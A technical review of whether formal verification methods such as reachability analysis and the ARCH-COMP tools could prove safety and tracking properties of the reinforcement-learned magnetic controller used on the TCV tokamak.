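# The TCV reinforcement-learned plasma controller as a target for formal verification

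## The TCV controller and what a formal proof about it would mean

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel ringed with magnetic coils that hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls. It is the leading design for a fusion power plant. The Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV) is a research tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, part of the technical university EPFL. In February 2022, a team from EPFL and the AI company DeepMind reported that a small neural network had controlled TCV's coils directly. The team had trained the network entirely in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical score. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes the design in enough detail that we can ask what could be proved about it.

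Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically instead of testing for them. Researchers have extended it to neural networks, including networks that control physical systems. The TCV controller is a difficult case for their tools because, although the network is small, it controls a plasma.

### Why the plasma needs constant correction

TCV's vessel is 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide, and the ring of plasma has a radius of 0.88 metres. A discharge, or single run of the machine, lasts at most three seconds, after which TCV needs 15 minutes to cool down, according to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022). Two sets of coils confine the plasma. The toroidal field coils, together with a large current in the plasma itself, produce field lines that wind helically around the ring. The poloidal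 field coils, which a controller uses, add a field that pushes and pulls on the plasma's cross-section, according to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025).

Physicists stretch the plasma's cross-section vertically because a tall plasma keeps its heat longer than a round one, but this makes its vertical position unstable. *An optimal real-time controller for vertical plasma stabilization* (Cruz, Moret and colleagues, 2014) describes the mechanism on TCV. If the plasma slips down a little, the lower coils pull it further down, and they pull harder the closer it gets. Without correction, a displacement z₀ grows roughly as z₀·e^(γt), where γ is the growth rate. The metal vessel slows this growth because a moving plasma induces currents in the wall that oppose the motion. Plasmas are therefore easier to stabilize in large, thick-walled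 machines. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (Wai, Boyer and colleagues, 2026) gives sample growth rates of 5 to 20 Hz for ITER, the giant tokamak under construction in France, and 100 to 400 Hz for DIII-D in San Diego. One of the TCV plasmas of 2022 exceeded 1.4 kHz, a rate at which a displacement nearly triples every 0.7 milliseconds.

Besides the vertical position, the controller has to hold the radial position, the total plasma current and the plasma's shape. The shape is the outline of the last closed flux surface, the outermost magnetic surface that closes on itself inside the vessel. This outline touches the wall in a "limited" plasma but not in a "diverted" one, where it has a corner at an X-point. The poloidal field vanishes at the X-point, and exhaust flows from there to a chosen part of the wall.

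### Layers of controllers, and the network that replaced them

Engineers conventionally build the controller in layers. They first calculate the coil currents that would produce the shape they want at each moment, which gives a precomputed programme of currents and voltages. Real plasmas depart from this programme, so separate feedback loops correct the vertical position, the radial position and the plasma current. Each loop is a PID controller, whose output is a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Most designs add an outer loop for the shape. No sensor measures the shape, so the control computer infers it in real time by working out which distribution of current in the plasma would account for the magnetic readings.

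The shape loop usually relies on a linear approximation. Close to a given equilibrium, a small change δI in the coil currents moves the shape by about T·δI, where T is a matrix that engineers compute from the physics. To correct a shape error e, the controller requests the current change −T⁻¹e, or the closest available substitute when T has no inverse. The control loops can interfere with each other. Wai and colleagues report that interaction with the shape loop degraded vertical control on NSTX-U, a tokamak at Princeton. The standard remedy is to run the vertical loop much faster than the rest, so that each loop can handle the other's effects as a disturbance.

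Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that these controllers usually work, but object to the labour of designing and tuning them again for each new plasma shape. They replace the whole stack with a single network. At each control step, every 0.1 milliseconds, the network takes in 92 measurements and the references, which are the target values for current, outline and X-points at that moment. It returns a voltage for each of 19 coil circuits, without computing an explicit error or a separate estimate of the shape.

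*Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the slides of a workshop talk (Tracey, 2023), compares classical controllers with the learned one. The parameters of a classical controller usually have a clear relation to some aspect of its performance, while the learned controller is a "black-box agent". Integral control nominally drives a steady error to zero, but the network offers no such certainty. Stability is also harder to prove for the network. For a linear controller acting on a linear model, an engineer can check whether the loop is stable by computing a few eigenvalues. Linearising a network with a quarter of a million parameters gives a similar answer only very close to one operating point.

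### From objectives to hardware

Work on each controller began with a reward function. The designer lists what the experiment should achieve, such as a given plasma current or a plasma outline through given points, and a formula turns the error in each target into a quality score between 0 and 1. The scores are combined into one number, weighted so that improving the worst score raises that number most. Certain events, such as too much current in a coil, end the simulated run immediately and give the network a large penalty.

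The team trained two networks together in FGE, EPFL's simulator of the plasma equilibrium and the currents in the surrounding conductors. Heiß, Merle and colleagues (2025) document the simulator's current form in *FGE*. The actor network chose the voltages, while the critic network learned to estimate how much future reward a given choice would bring. The training algorithm used those estimates to improve the actor. The team ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, and training a controller generally took one to three days. Nobody knows the exact resistivity, pressure or current profile of a future plasma, so the team drew these values at random at the start of each simulated run, within ranges taken from past experiments, and hid them from the networks. The simulation also included sensor noise, delays and voltage offsets.

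The team compiled the actor and its references, but not the critic, into a program for TCV's control computer. A conventional controller formed the plasma, then passed all 19 circuits to the actor at a preset moment, the handover. The team did not change the actor's weights after training. This "zero-shot" transfer is the most striking claim of the 2022 work, but it applies to each finished controller, not to the project as a whole. According to Tracey's slides, deployment "mostly just worked", but the team had to iterate on the reward design to get stability and upgrade the simulator before it had a successful controller.

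### What the experiments showed

The main experiment covered the manoeuvres of a full discharge. The actor took over at 0.0872 seconds and stabilised the plasma current at 110 kA. It raised the current to 150 kA and stretched the plasma from an elongation (height over width) of 1.24 to 1.44, which increased the growth rate to 150 Hz. Then it shifted the plasma vertically by 10 centimetres, formed a diverted shape with an X-point, reversed these changes and ramped the current down to 70 kA for a safe shutdown.

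Degrave and colleagues considered 5 kA in plasma current and 2 centimetres in shape a reasonable target for accuracy. Over the full window, from 0.1 to 1.0 seconds, the root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 0.62 kA in current and 0.75 centimetres in shape, and during the diverted stretch it fell to 0.28 kA and 0.53 centimetres. The reconstruction used to determine the plasma's actual outline is itself typically accurate to about a centimetre, so the shape errors are about as small as could have been measured. Other discharges produced a plasma with an elongation of 1.9, an ITER-like shape under external heating, a shape with negative triangularity (a reversed D), a "snowflake" with two X-points close together, and "droplets", two separate plasmas that the actor held in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds.

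Much of the same team later improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and ran new discharges on TCV, as described in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023). By October 2026 reinforcement learning had also controlled the magnets of DIII-D and of the Chinese machines EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U, according to *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026).

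### Testing and proof

A discharge is a single trajectory, with one starting plasma, one history of noise and one set of references. The 2022 team ran one pair of discharges with the same controller and objectives, and the two went similarly until the heating came on in one of them. This result is encouraging, but it covers only two trajectories.

Simulation allows many more tests. Adishchev and colleagues tested a learned controller for EAST on 1,024 simulated scenarios, spread evenly through an 11-dimensional space of targets. The controller formed a diverted plasma in 86% of them and still had one at the end in 58%. A designer can use these results to learn where the controller fails. But even if it had succeeded in every scenario, the targets between the 1,024 points would remain untested, and in 11 dimensions they make up nearly all of the space.

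A proof covers all the points at once. It needs a specification, the precise statement to be proved, which sets out the starting states, the disturbances, the duration, and what must or must not happen. It also needs a mathematical model of the plant, the physical system under control, here the plasma, coils, vessel and power supplies. A proof is weaker than a discharge in this respect, because every TCV experiment tests the real plasma and power supplies, whereas a theorem about the actor and FGE would cover nothing that FGE leaves out.

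The *reachable set* is the set of all states the system can be in at a given time, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbance. If it contains no unsafe states at any time during the specified period, no trajectory reaches one, and the property holds.

Computing the exact reachable set is infeasible for most systems that contain a neural network. Tools instead compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler set (such as a box) that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set but may be much larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set.

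A method is *sound* if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. A sound method can still fail to prove many true properties. When an over-approximation touches the unsafe states, the controller may be dangerous or the box may be too big, and the calculation alone cannot determine which.

*Open-loop verification* concerns the network alone. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, define it as showing that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) stays out of an unsafe set P. For the TCV actor, one could check whether any measurements within some range, combined with given references, produce a voltage command above a chosen limit.

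*Closed-loop verification* concerns the network and the plant running together. The actor's voltages change the plasma, and the resulting measurements go back into the actor, so the tool has to propagate its over-approximation through the loop at every control step. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that the over-approximation error accumulates from step to step.

An open-loop result cannot replace a closed-loop one. Because the plant is unstable, the plasma can drift into the wall even when every voltage command is within its limits. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that the two problems have separate tool competitions, VNN-COMP for networks alone and a category of ARCH-COMP for networks in control loops.

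### Why ask for a proof here

A disruption is a sudden loss of the confined plasma, and it can damage a machine. Training in a simulator penalised the conditions that lead to disruptions, which discourages those conditions but does not rule them out. Degrave and colleagues, who designed the controllers, write that they "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". For a tokamak that cannot tolerate certain kinds of disruption, they recommend a protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock. As future work, they suggest quantifying the controller's robustness by analysing the non-linear dynamics.

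Losing a plasma is tolerable in TCV but may not be in a power plant. In *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation*, Rizqan, Hole and Gretton (2025) argue that the consequences of such failures call for rigorous formal verification of tokamak control systems. Their own demonstration is open-loop, on a small network that computes plasma equilibria but does not control anything. Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) addressed the risk through controller design instead. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, they cite machine protection as a concern with reinforcement learning, and in their TCV experiments they kept a classical controller between the neural network and the coils.

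There appears to be no published proof about the 2022 controller, open-loop or closed-loop. What verification tools could do with it therefore has to be inferred from the systems they have handled, and that inference depends on the sizes below. The figures for the networks, signals and timing come from Degrave and colleagues and Tracey and colleagues. The grid and vessel figures come from a TCV discharge that Heiß and colleagues re-simulated in 2025, so the 2022 training settings may have differed.

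| Part of the loop | What it is | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Feedforward network; the only one that runs on the machine | 266,280 parameters as trained |
| Critic | Recurrent network; training only | 718,337 parameters |
| Inputs | Magnetic and coil-current measurements, plus references | 92 measurements; references include 32 outline points |
| Outputs | Voltage commands to the coil circuits | 19 |
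| Plant model | FGE: plasma equilibrium with conductor currents | 28 × 65 grid; 80 vessel-current modes |
| Rate | One control step every 0.1 ms | 10 kHz, with 50 µs per step for the control algorithm |

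## The properties a proof would have to establish

The 2022 team trained the actor to sustain the plasma, hold its position and control its shape, goals that Tracey's slides list in rising order of ambition. To prove that the actor meets these goals, we must first restate them as claims that are either true or false of the actor and the plant model together. This requires several decisions that training left open.

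### The general form

Let x(t) be the state of the plant at time t. In FGE this consists mainly of the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma. Let p stand for the plasma properties that nobody knows in advance, and d(t) for disturbances such as sensor noise and power-supply offsets. A specification for one discharge then has this form:

*For every start x(0) in X₀, every p in P and every disturbance d(t) in D, the state x(t) stays outside an unsafe set U from time 0 to T, and lies inside a target set G(t) from t₀ to T.*

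The starting set X₀ surrounds the handover equilibrium. Degrave and colleagues began each training run from an equilibrium reconstructed from an earlier TCV experiment, but in a new experiment the conventional controller will deliver a slightly different plasma. The width of X₀ is a judgement, and the spread of past handovers would be a sensible guide. The duration T was one second, or 10,000 control steps, for most of the controllers.

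The proof need not cover every possible set of references, because the team compiled the table of targets into the program. A specification can therefore cover a single planned discharge, and it probably has to. Tracey and colleagues tested an actor trained for the main sequence of manoeuvres on altered targets in simulation, without retraining it. Raising the target current by 20 kA increased the current error from 0.5 to 5.7 kA, and moving the target shape down by 10 centimetres increased the shape error from 0.67 to 3.4 centimetres. A specification requiring errors within 5 kA and 2 centimetres for all such references would be false, so no tool could prove it.

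Verification researchers already work with statements of this kind. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) defines a problem by its initial states, perturbations, number of time steps, goal states and states to avoid. The controllers in that work receive the state directly, whereas the TCV actor receives 92 measurements, so a TCV specification also needs a model of the sensors. The same work defines a backward version of the problem, which is to find the initial states from which safe trajectories can start. For TCV, these would be the handover plasmas that the actor can safely accept.

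A plasma has to reach its target state and stay there. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) formalises this as a requirement that the system avoid the failure set at all times, reach the target set, and never leave it again. A single controller has to achieve this against every bounded disturbance, including one that responds adversarially to the state. In a tokamak, such a disturbance would be sensor noise that pushes the plasma in the worst direction at every step.

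### From a distribution of plasmas to a range

FGE does not calculate how heat and current spread through the plasma. Instead, its user supplies a few numbers, and the team varied three of them in training. The plasma resistance R_p affects how the total current evolves. The normalised pressure β_p is the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic pressure. The third is q_A, the safety factor at the plasma's axis, which determines how sharply the current peaks in the middle. (A field line's safety factor is the number of times it circles the torus the long way for each time it circles the short way.)

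Degrave and colleagues drew the three hidden values independently from log-uniform distributions, in which a value is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4. They held the values constant throughout each simulated run. TCV cannot measure these values directly, so the actor had to learn voltages that worked for any combination.

A log-uniform distribution has end points, so the set P is a box with one interval for each parameter. Gaussian sensor noise has no largest value, so someone has to choose a cut-off for D. A single failure anywhere in the box would defeat a proof, but its effect on training depends heavily on how often that plasma occurs. The chance that all three values fall in the top 5% of their logarithmic ranges is 1 in 8,000. A perfect second earns 100 points of reward. Leaving termination penalties aside, an actor that earned nothing in that corner of the box would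 lose about 0.01 points on average, which would hardly affect training.

Real plasmas do get close to the edges of the training range. Tracey and colleagues trained an actor with a stricter shape reward, and in simulation its shape error was about half that of their updated baseline (0.18 centimetres against 0.35). On TCV its error was larger than the baseline's (0.86 centimetres against 0.70). One of their hypotheses is that the plasma's resistivity in that discharge was near the edge of the training range, where the stricter actor may have been less robust.

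A specification could instead keep the distribution and require a probability. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) defines the probability that a system stays in a safe set throughout a period, and evaluates it under an adversary's worst-case strategy. A statement that 99.9% of plasmas survive would be closer to what training optimises. But a percentage based on the training distribution would be only as accurate as that distribution, which the team chose to make the actor robust, not to predict how often each plasma will occur.

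The theorem would also have to specify whether p can change during a discharge. In the externally heated TCV experiment, β_p rose to 1.12 while the actor was in control. A theorem about constant parameters would not cover that discharge, even if p stayed inside P throughout. Letting p vary freely within P would cover it, but the proof would be harder because it would also have to handle jumps that no plasma makes. A limit on how fast p can change would be the sensible compromise, but the training set-up does not specify one.

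### Three properties, from easier to harder

| Property | What must hold for every allowed start, plasma and disturbance |
|---|---|
| Operating limits | The current in each coil circuit i stays between −I_max,i and +I_max,i, and the edge safety factor stays at or above q_min |
| Vertical position | The plasma's height stays within a distance Δz of its reference |
| Tracking | Plasma current stays within 5 kA of its reference, and each target point on the outline lies within 2 cm of the plasma boundary |

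The limits on coil current and on the safety factor at the plasma's edge were both among the termination conditions, the events that ended a simulated run. Coil limits matter because a coil at its maximum current can't be driven any harder to correct the plasma. In large superconducting machines such as ITER, reaching these limits can lead to loss of control and then a major disruption, according to *Implementation of an ITER-relevant QP-based Current Limit Avoidance algorithm in the TCV* (2025). A low safety factor at the edge makes the plasma prone to large-scale instabilities.

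The values of I_max,i and q_min depend on the machine. In Adishchev and colleagues' simulations of their EAST controller, the coils were rated at 12.5 kA, and a run ended when the edge safety factor fell below 2. In the three runs they describe in detail, the edge safety factor stayed above 5 and no coil current exceeded 11.1 kA. Their controller commands changes in coil current, so a clamp on its output can enforce the current limit by construction. The TCV actor commands voltages, and the resulting currents also depend on what the plasma, the vessel and the other coils induce, so bounding them requires a closed-loop argument.

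This is still the easiest of the three properties to state, at least for the coils, because their currents are state variables and each limit is an inequality. The edge safety factor, however, has to be calculated from the computed equilibrium. Both limits should also hold between commands. The team checked the termination conditions at each of the five time steps FGE took per control step.

The unsafe set should not include every termination condition. *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022) gives three examples of these conditions: excessive currents, a plasma too far from its target, and a solver that did not converge. Non-convergence is a failure of the numerical method and may not correspond to anything in the plasma. Other conditions and rewards kept the actor away from regions that the simulator, FGE, represents poorly. A specification should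 exclude those regions too, since a theorem about FGE is worth little there.

Some of these exclusions need a time limit. TCV's power supplies can stick at zero current when a coil changes polarity and the requested voltage is too low. The team therefore rewarded the actor for avoiding currents near zero, and it learned to cross zero with a higher voltage. A coil that has to change polarity cannot avoid currents near zero entirely, but a specification could limit how long the current stays there to a time τ, taken from the behaviour of the power supplies.

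**Vertical position.** Proving the second property requires showing that the feedback works. Δz could be the distance from the target at which a training run ended. The difficulty of the proof depends on the references. When Degrave and colleagues specified only position and plasma current, the actor made the plasma nearly round, which removed the vertical instability. A proof for that discharge would be of little use for a plasma with an elongation of 1.9.

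The length of time a proof covers also matters. In one of the later TCV discharges, Tracey and colleagues used an actor trained for greater X-point accuracy on a snowflake plasma. It brought the two X-points to the intended distance, but the vertical oscillations grew and the plasma disrupted 0.578 seconds after handover. A bound on vertical position over the first half second might well have held for this discharge. Asymptotic stability, meaning that disturbances die away, would rule out slowly growing oscillations. Boundedness for a fixed time is a weaker property, but because a discharge ends, a bound that covers all of it is enough.

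**Tracking.** The tolerances are the accuracy targets of Degrave and colleagues, who add that requirements depend on the experiment. The specification has to hold at every point and every moment, but the errors reported on TCV are root-mean-square averages over the whole window (and, for the shape, over 32 target points). These averages are smaller than the tolerances, but individual errors could still exceed them. The main experiment's average shape error of 0.75 centimetres is consistent with up to 14% of the individual errors being 2 centimetres or more, since (0.75/2)² ≈ 0.14. For the plasma with an elongation of 1.9, where the average was 1.6 centimetres, the same calculation gives 64%. The true shares are probably much lower, but they can't be determined from the averages.

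The actor also takes a short time to settle, so the general form has a separate t₀. Degrave and colleagues measured accuracy from 0.1 seconds, about 13 milliseconds after the handover, and a specification could do the same. It can also allow nonzero errors, which some of the 2022 controllers would need because they settled at a small constant offset from their targets.

### Why the shape is awkward to specify

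The simulator's state includes the plasma current as a single number, but not the plasma's boundary, which has to be computed. A program first solves the Grad–Shafranov equation, which balances the plasma's pressure against the magnetic force, for the magnetic flux ψ across the vessel. It then looks for X-points and contact with the wall, calculates the flux value ψ_b at the boundary, and traces the contour where ψ = ψ_b. In their analysis of the experiments, Degrave and colleagues turned this contour into a polygon of 128 points and measured the shortest distance to it from each of the 32 target points. In the spacecraft docking benchmark, by contrast, the safety condition is a speed limit written directly in terms of the craft's position and velocity.

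This procedure is routine for one state, but a verification tool has to bound its result for a set of states, which means bounding the solution of an equation that the simulator solves by iteration. The set may also contain both limited plasmas, where the wall determines ψ_b, and diverted plasmas, where an X-point does, so the tool has to cover both cases and the switch between them. In the snowflake discharge that disrupted, the boundary switched back and forth between two X-points before the end.

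Comparing fluxes avoids the need to trace the contour. Felici's list of reward components includes the difference in normalised flux at the target points, which is zero when the boundary passes through them. This still requires the solved equilibrium, but not the polygon or the search for the nearest point. A small flux difference Δψ corresponds to a distance of about |Δψ|/|∇ψ|, where ∇ψ is the gradient of the flux, but this conversion fails at an X-point, where the gradient is zero. A flux tolerance therefore does little to limit the distance error at the X-point, where the outline has its corner, so the X-point needs a separate condition on its location.

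Even the distance version checks only that the boundary passes close to each target point, so the boundary could bulge towards the wall between two points without violating the specification. The unsafe set would have to include states in which the boundary is closer to the wall than a minimum clearance.

### Why the reward cannot serve as the specification

The reward function expresses in code what the designers wanted, but the first obstacle to using it in a proof is that it has no thresholds in the right places. With the default settings of 2022, which Tracey and colleagues report, the shape score is 1 for an error of up to 5 millimetres and falls smoothly to 0.1 at 5 centimetres. By their formula, an error of 1.9 centimetres scores about 0.57 and an error of 2.1 centimetres about 0.52, so the score has no sharp drop at 2 centimetres.

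The scores are then merged, and goals can compensate for each other. Tracey and colleagues combine scores xᵢ with weights wᵢ as

R = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ),

where a strongly negative α makes the worst score dominate. Take two equally weighted goals, shape and current, and α = −5. An actor that scores 0.50 on shape and 0.90 on current receives R ≈ 0.55, and so does an actor that scores 0.55 on both. The first has a shape error of about 2.2 centimetres and the second is just inside 2. Proving that R stays above 0.54 at every step would therefore not prove the shape property.

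Adishchev and colleagues observed such a trade. They gave their EAST controller a large bonus for forming a diverted plasma, and it learned to do so by stretching the plasma much faster than its references prescribed. They suspect that this made the transition smoother and more stable, so it may have been good control, but it was still a departure from the targets that the reward encouraged.

Limits go through the same conversion. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024) starts from a specification, a set of constraints of the form gᵢ(x) ≤ Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is a limit that the user sets. The method then replaces each constraint with a penalty term and adds it to a reward for bringing the plasma current down, so a violation lowers the reward but is no longer ruled out. The TCV controller was trained with a large penalty for termination, but training still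 weighted that penalty by how often the actor incurred it.

Degrave and colleagues also discounted future rewards in training by a factor of 0.99 per control step, so an event 50 milliseconds away carries less than 1% of its full weight in the choice of the present voltage. A coil current that drifts towards its limit over half a second has little effect on that choice until late, whereas a specification gives every moment up to T the same weight.

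Like a reward, a specification doesn't cover a requirement that nobody wrote down. In early experiments, the actor tended to use other coils to do part of the work of one of the two ohmic coils, which normally drive the plasma current. This met all the stated objectives but put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. The team noticed and added a reward for keeping the two ohmic currents close together. A proof of the three properties in the table would have succeeded just as well for the earlier actor, despite those forces.

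## How closed-loop verification tools work and what they have solved

Reachability analysis is the usual way to prove a specification about a neural controller. One control step at a time, a tool over-approximates the set of states the system can reach and checks that it never touches the unsafe set. Several research groups maintain such tools and have compared them on shared benchmarks at ARCH-COMP every year since 2019.

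### One control step of the calculation

Suppose the plant obeys a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the network's command. The network reads x at the start of each control step, and the command then stays constant until the next one, an arrangement called sample-and-hold. At step k the tool has a set X̂ₖ that contains every state the plant could be in. It then does four things:

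1. It bounds the network's output over X̂ₖ, usually layer by layer. This gives a set Uₖ that contains every command the network could issue.
2. It pushes the states in X̂ₖ and the commands in Uₖ through the differential equation. This gives one set for the end of the control step and another, the *tube*, for all the moments in between.
3. It checks the tube against the unsafe set.
4. It encloses the end set in a shape simple enough to store. This becomes X̂ₖ₊₁, and the cycle starts again.

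The tube matters because the plant could enter the unsafe set and leave it again between two commands.

Each operation may add states to the set but never drops one. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, write the argument out for a system that moves in discrete steps, where Φ is the exact map from one state to the next:

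X̂ₖ₊₁ = qₖ(X̂ₖ) ⊕ Eₖ ⊇ Φ(X̂ₖ).

Here qₖ is a polynomial that approximates Φ over the current set, and Eₖ is a set containing every possible error of this approximation. The operation ⊕ adds each element of one set to each element of the other. X̂₀ is the starting set. If X̂ₖ contains all the states reachable at step k, then X̂ₖ₊₁ contains all those reachable at step k + 1, so by induction the calculated sets include every reachable state.

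If a tool fails to prove a specification, the specification may still hold. To disprove it, the tool needs a trajectory that violates it. Some tools therefore begin with random simulations. If a simulation violates the specification, the tool CORA recomputes that trajectory with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation is not rigorous.

### How error enters, and how splitting reduces it

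Feedback works because the command depends on the state, and a crude calculation loses this dependence. Suppose a one-dimensional plant has next state x + u, and its controller returns u = −x/2. The next state is then x/2, so a starting set of [−1, 1] shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5]. A verification tool correctly finds that u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], but if it then adds the ranges of x and u as though the two were unrelated, it gets [−1.5, 1.5], which is larger than the starting set.

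The extra states come from combinations that never occur, such as x = 1 with u = 0.5. On TCV, the equivalent would be a plasma that has moved down while the coils push it further down. A calculation that allows such combinations can't show that the feedback stabilises the system, and each later step starts from a set that is already too large.

Storing the set as a box also discards relations between the state's coordinates, and the resulting overestimate is called wrapping error. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area, and another such rotation doubles the area again.

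Tools can avoid some of this by keeping track of how states and commands are related. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, combines the network π and a discrete-time plant into a single function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), and bounds g directly. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, write states and commands as linear formulas in shared symbols, so terms can cancel when the plant combines them. A tool can also bound several control steps as one function, which avoids enclosing the set of states in a box at every step. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, note that composing more steps gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

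Splitting reduces the error even if the tool still ignores the link between x and u. In the example, suppose the tool cuts [−1, 1] into N equal pieces and analyses each one separately. Within a small piece, x and u vary little, so mismatched pairs add less error. The combined result is [−(0.5 + 1/N), 0.5 + 1/N]. Two pieces give [−1, 1] and ten give [−0.6, 0.6], which is close to the true answer.

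The number of boxes to check grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Splitting each coordinate into ten pieces makes 10 boxes in one dimension and a trillion in twelve. Tools therefore split only some coordinates, or only the boxes for which the proof has failed.

### What the main tools keep and lose

**CORA**, from the Technical University of Munich, stores sets as polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope consists of all points c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, where c and the vectors g are fixed and each factor β ranges from −1 to 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of factors, so it can have curved sides. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) shows how to pass such a set through a network. The method replaces each neuron's activation function with a quadratic polynomial over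 the range of inputs the neuron can receive, then adds a bound on the error.

The state and the command can then share factors. In the example above, x = α and u = −α/2, so x + u = α/2, which is exact. With a real network, approximation errors weaken the link between state and command but do not remove it. The description of the set also grows with every layer, so the tool has to simplify it repeatedly, which loses detail.

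**CROWN-Reach**, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, handles the plant with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains its error. For the network, the tool computes two linear functions of the state that enclose the output:

W₁x + b₁ ≤ π(x) ≤ W₂x + b₂.

The tool bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the state and substitutes these bounds into the plant's Taylor model, which preserves the linear part of the relationship between state and command. Any curvature in the network's response widens the gap between the two functions. GPUs can compute such bounds for very large networks, but the plant's Taylor models run on CPUs.

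**JuliaReach** also uses Taylor models for the plant, but it bounds the network with zonotopes. It has to convert between the two representations at each control step, which can lose precision.

Taylor models can also lose accuracy over wide sets, because a Taylor polynomial is most accurate near the point around which it is expanded, while reachability analysis needs one polynomial that is accurate over the whole set. Xie and Alanwar show this with 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1]. A degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the function's true range, and raising the degree makes it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times too wide. The example is extreme, but it shows why a set that has grown too wide can suddenly become impossible to bound.

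**immrax**, from Georgia Tech, tracks only the lower and upper limits of each coordinate, which together form a box. For a plant with n coordinates, it builds a larger system with 2n, one for each limit. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023), the lower limit of coordinate i moves at the lowest value of fᵢ on the box's lower face for that coordinate, and the upper limit moves at the highest value on the upper face. A single trajectory of the larger system bounds every trajectory of the original. This method is very fast, and linear bounds on the network preserve some of the link between state and command, but a box can't represent relations between coordinates. A newer algorithm in immrax recovers some of these relations by tracking polytopes, which can have slanted sides.

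*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presents CLIPPER, which uses branch-and-bound, the method behind the best tools for networks in isolation. CLIPPER unrolls the closed loop into one graph, with a copy of the network and the plant for every time step, and puts linear bounds on every nonlinear part. It computes a quick bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, and repeats this on the pieces.

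CLIPPER first runs a pass that takes little compute. It bounds the state at each step with a box and discards all relations between coordinates and between times. If that pass fails to prove the property, the tool keeps those relations by propagating linear bounds from the initial state through the unrolled graph. It can split the starting set, the state at any later step, or the input range of a single neuron. In a test on two benchmarks with a fixed number of splits, allowing splits at later steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the starting set alone.

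On the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, CLIPPER always split the state rather than a neuron, because most of the error came from bounding the plant. The networks in these benchmarks are small, and a larger one could account for more of the error. Akinwande and colleagues also tested CLIPPER on an emergency-braking system with a linear plant and a convolutional network that processes images as its controller. An earlier method had left 3,868 regions of the state space undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them with the help of a stopping-distance argument that needs no analysis of the network, and the researchers expect the remaining 2,752 to need neuron splits.

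### The 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the July 2026 competition. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. For every benchmark except docking, at least one tool found a proof or a counterexample, although CORA could verify CartPole only from a reduced starting set.

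The table gives each tool's proof time in seconds. "Unknown" means the tool ran without reaching a verdict, and a dash means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | State dimensions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | Unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 | 135 | Not verified | – |
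| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |

No tool is best on every problem. CORA proved the quadrotor property about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, but it could neither prove nor disprove the double pendulum property, which CROWN-Reach verified after splitting the set of starting states into 225 pieces.

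The two navigation rows show how much verification time depends on training. Both controllers steer the same simulated robot around the same obstacle, and both networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The designers trained the first by standard reinforcement learning and the second on whole sets of possible states so that small uncertainties in the state would not change its behaviour much. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster. The noise and random plasma parameters in the TCV actor's training may have had a similar effect, but that training used individual simulated states.

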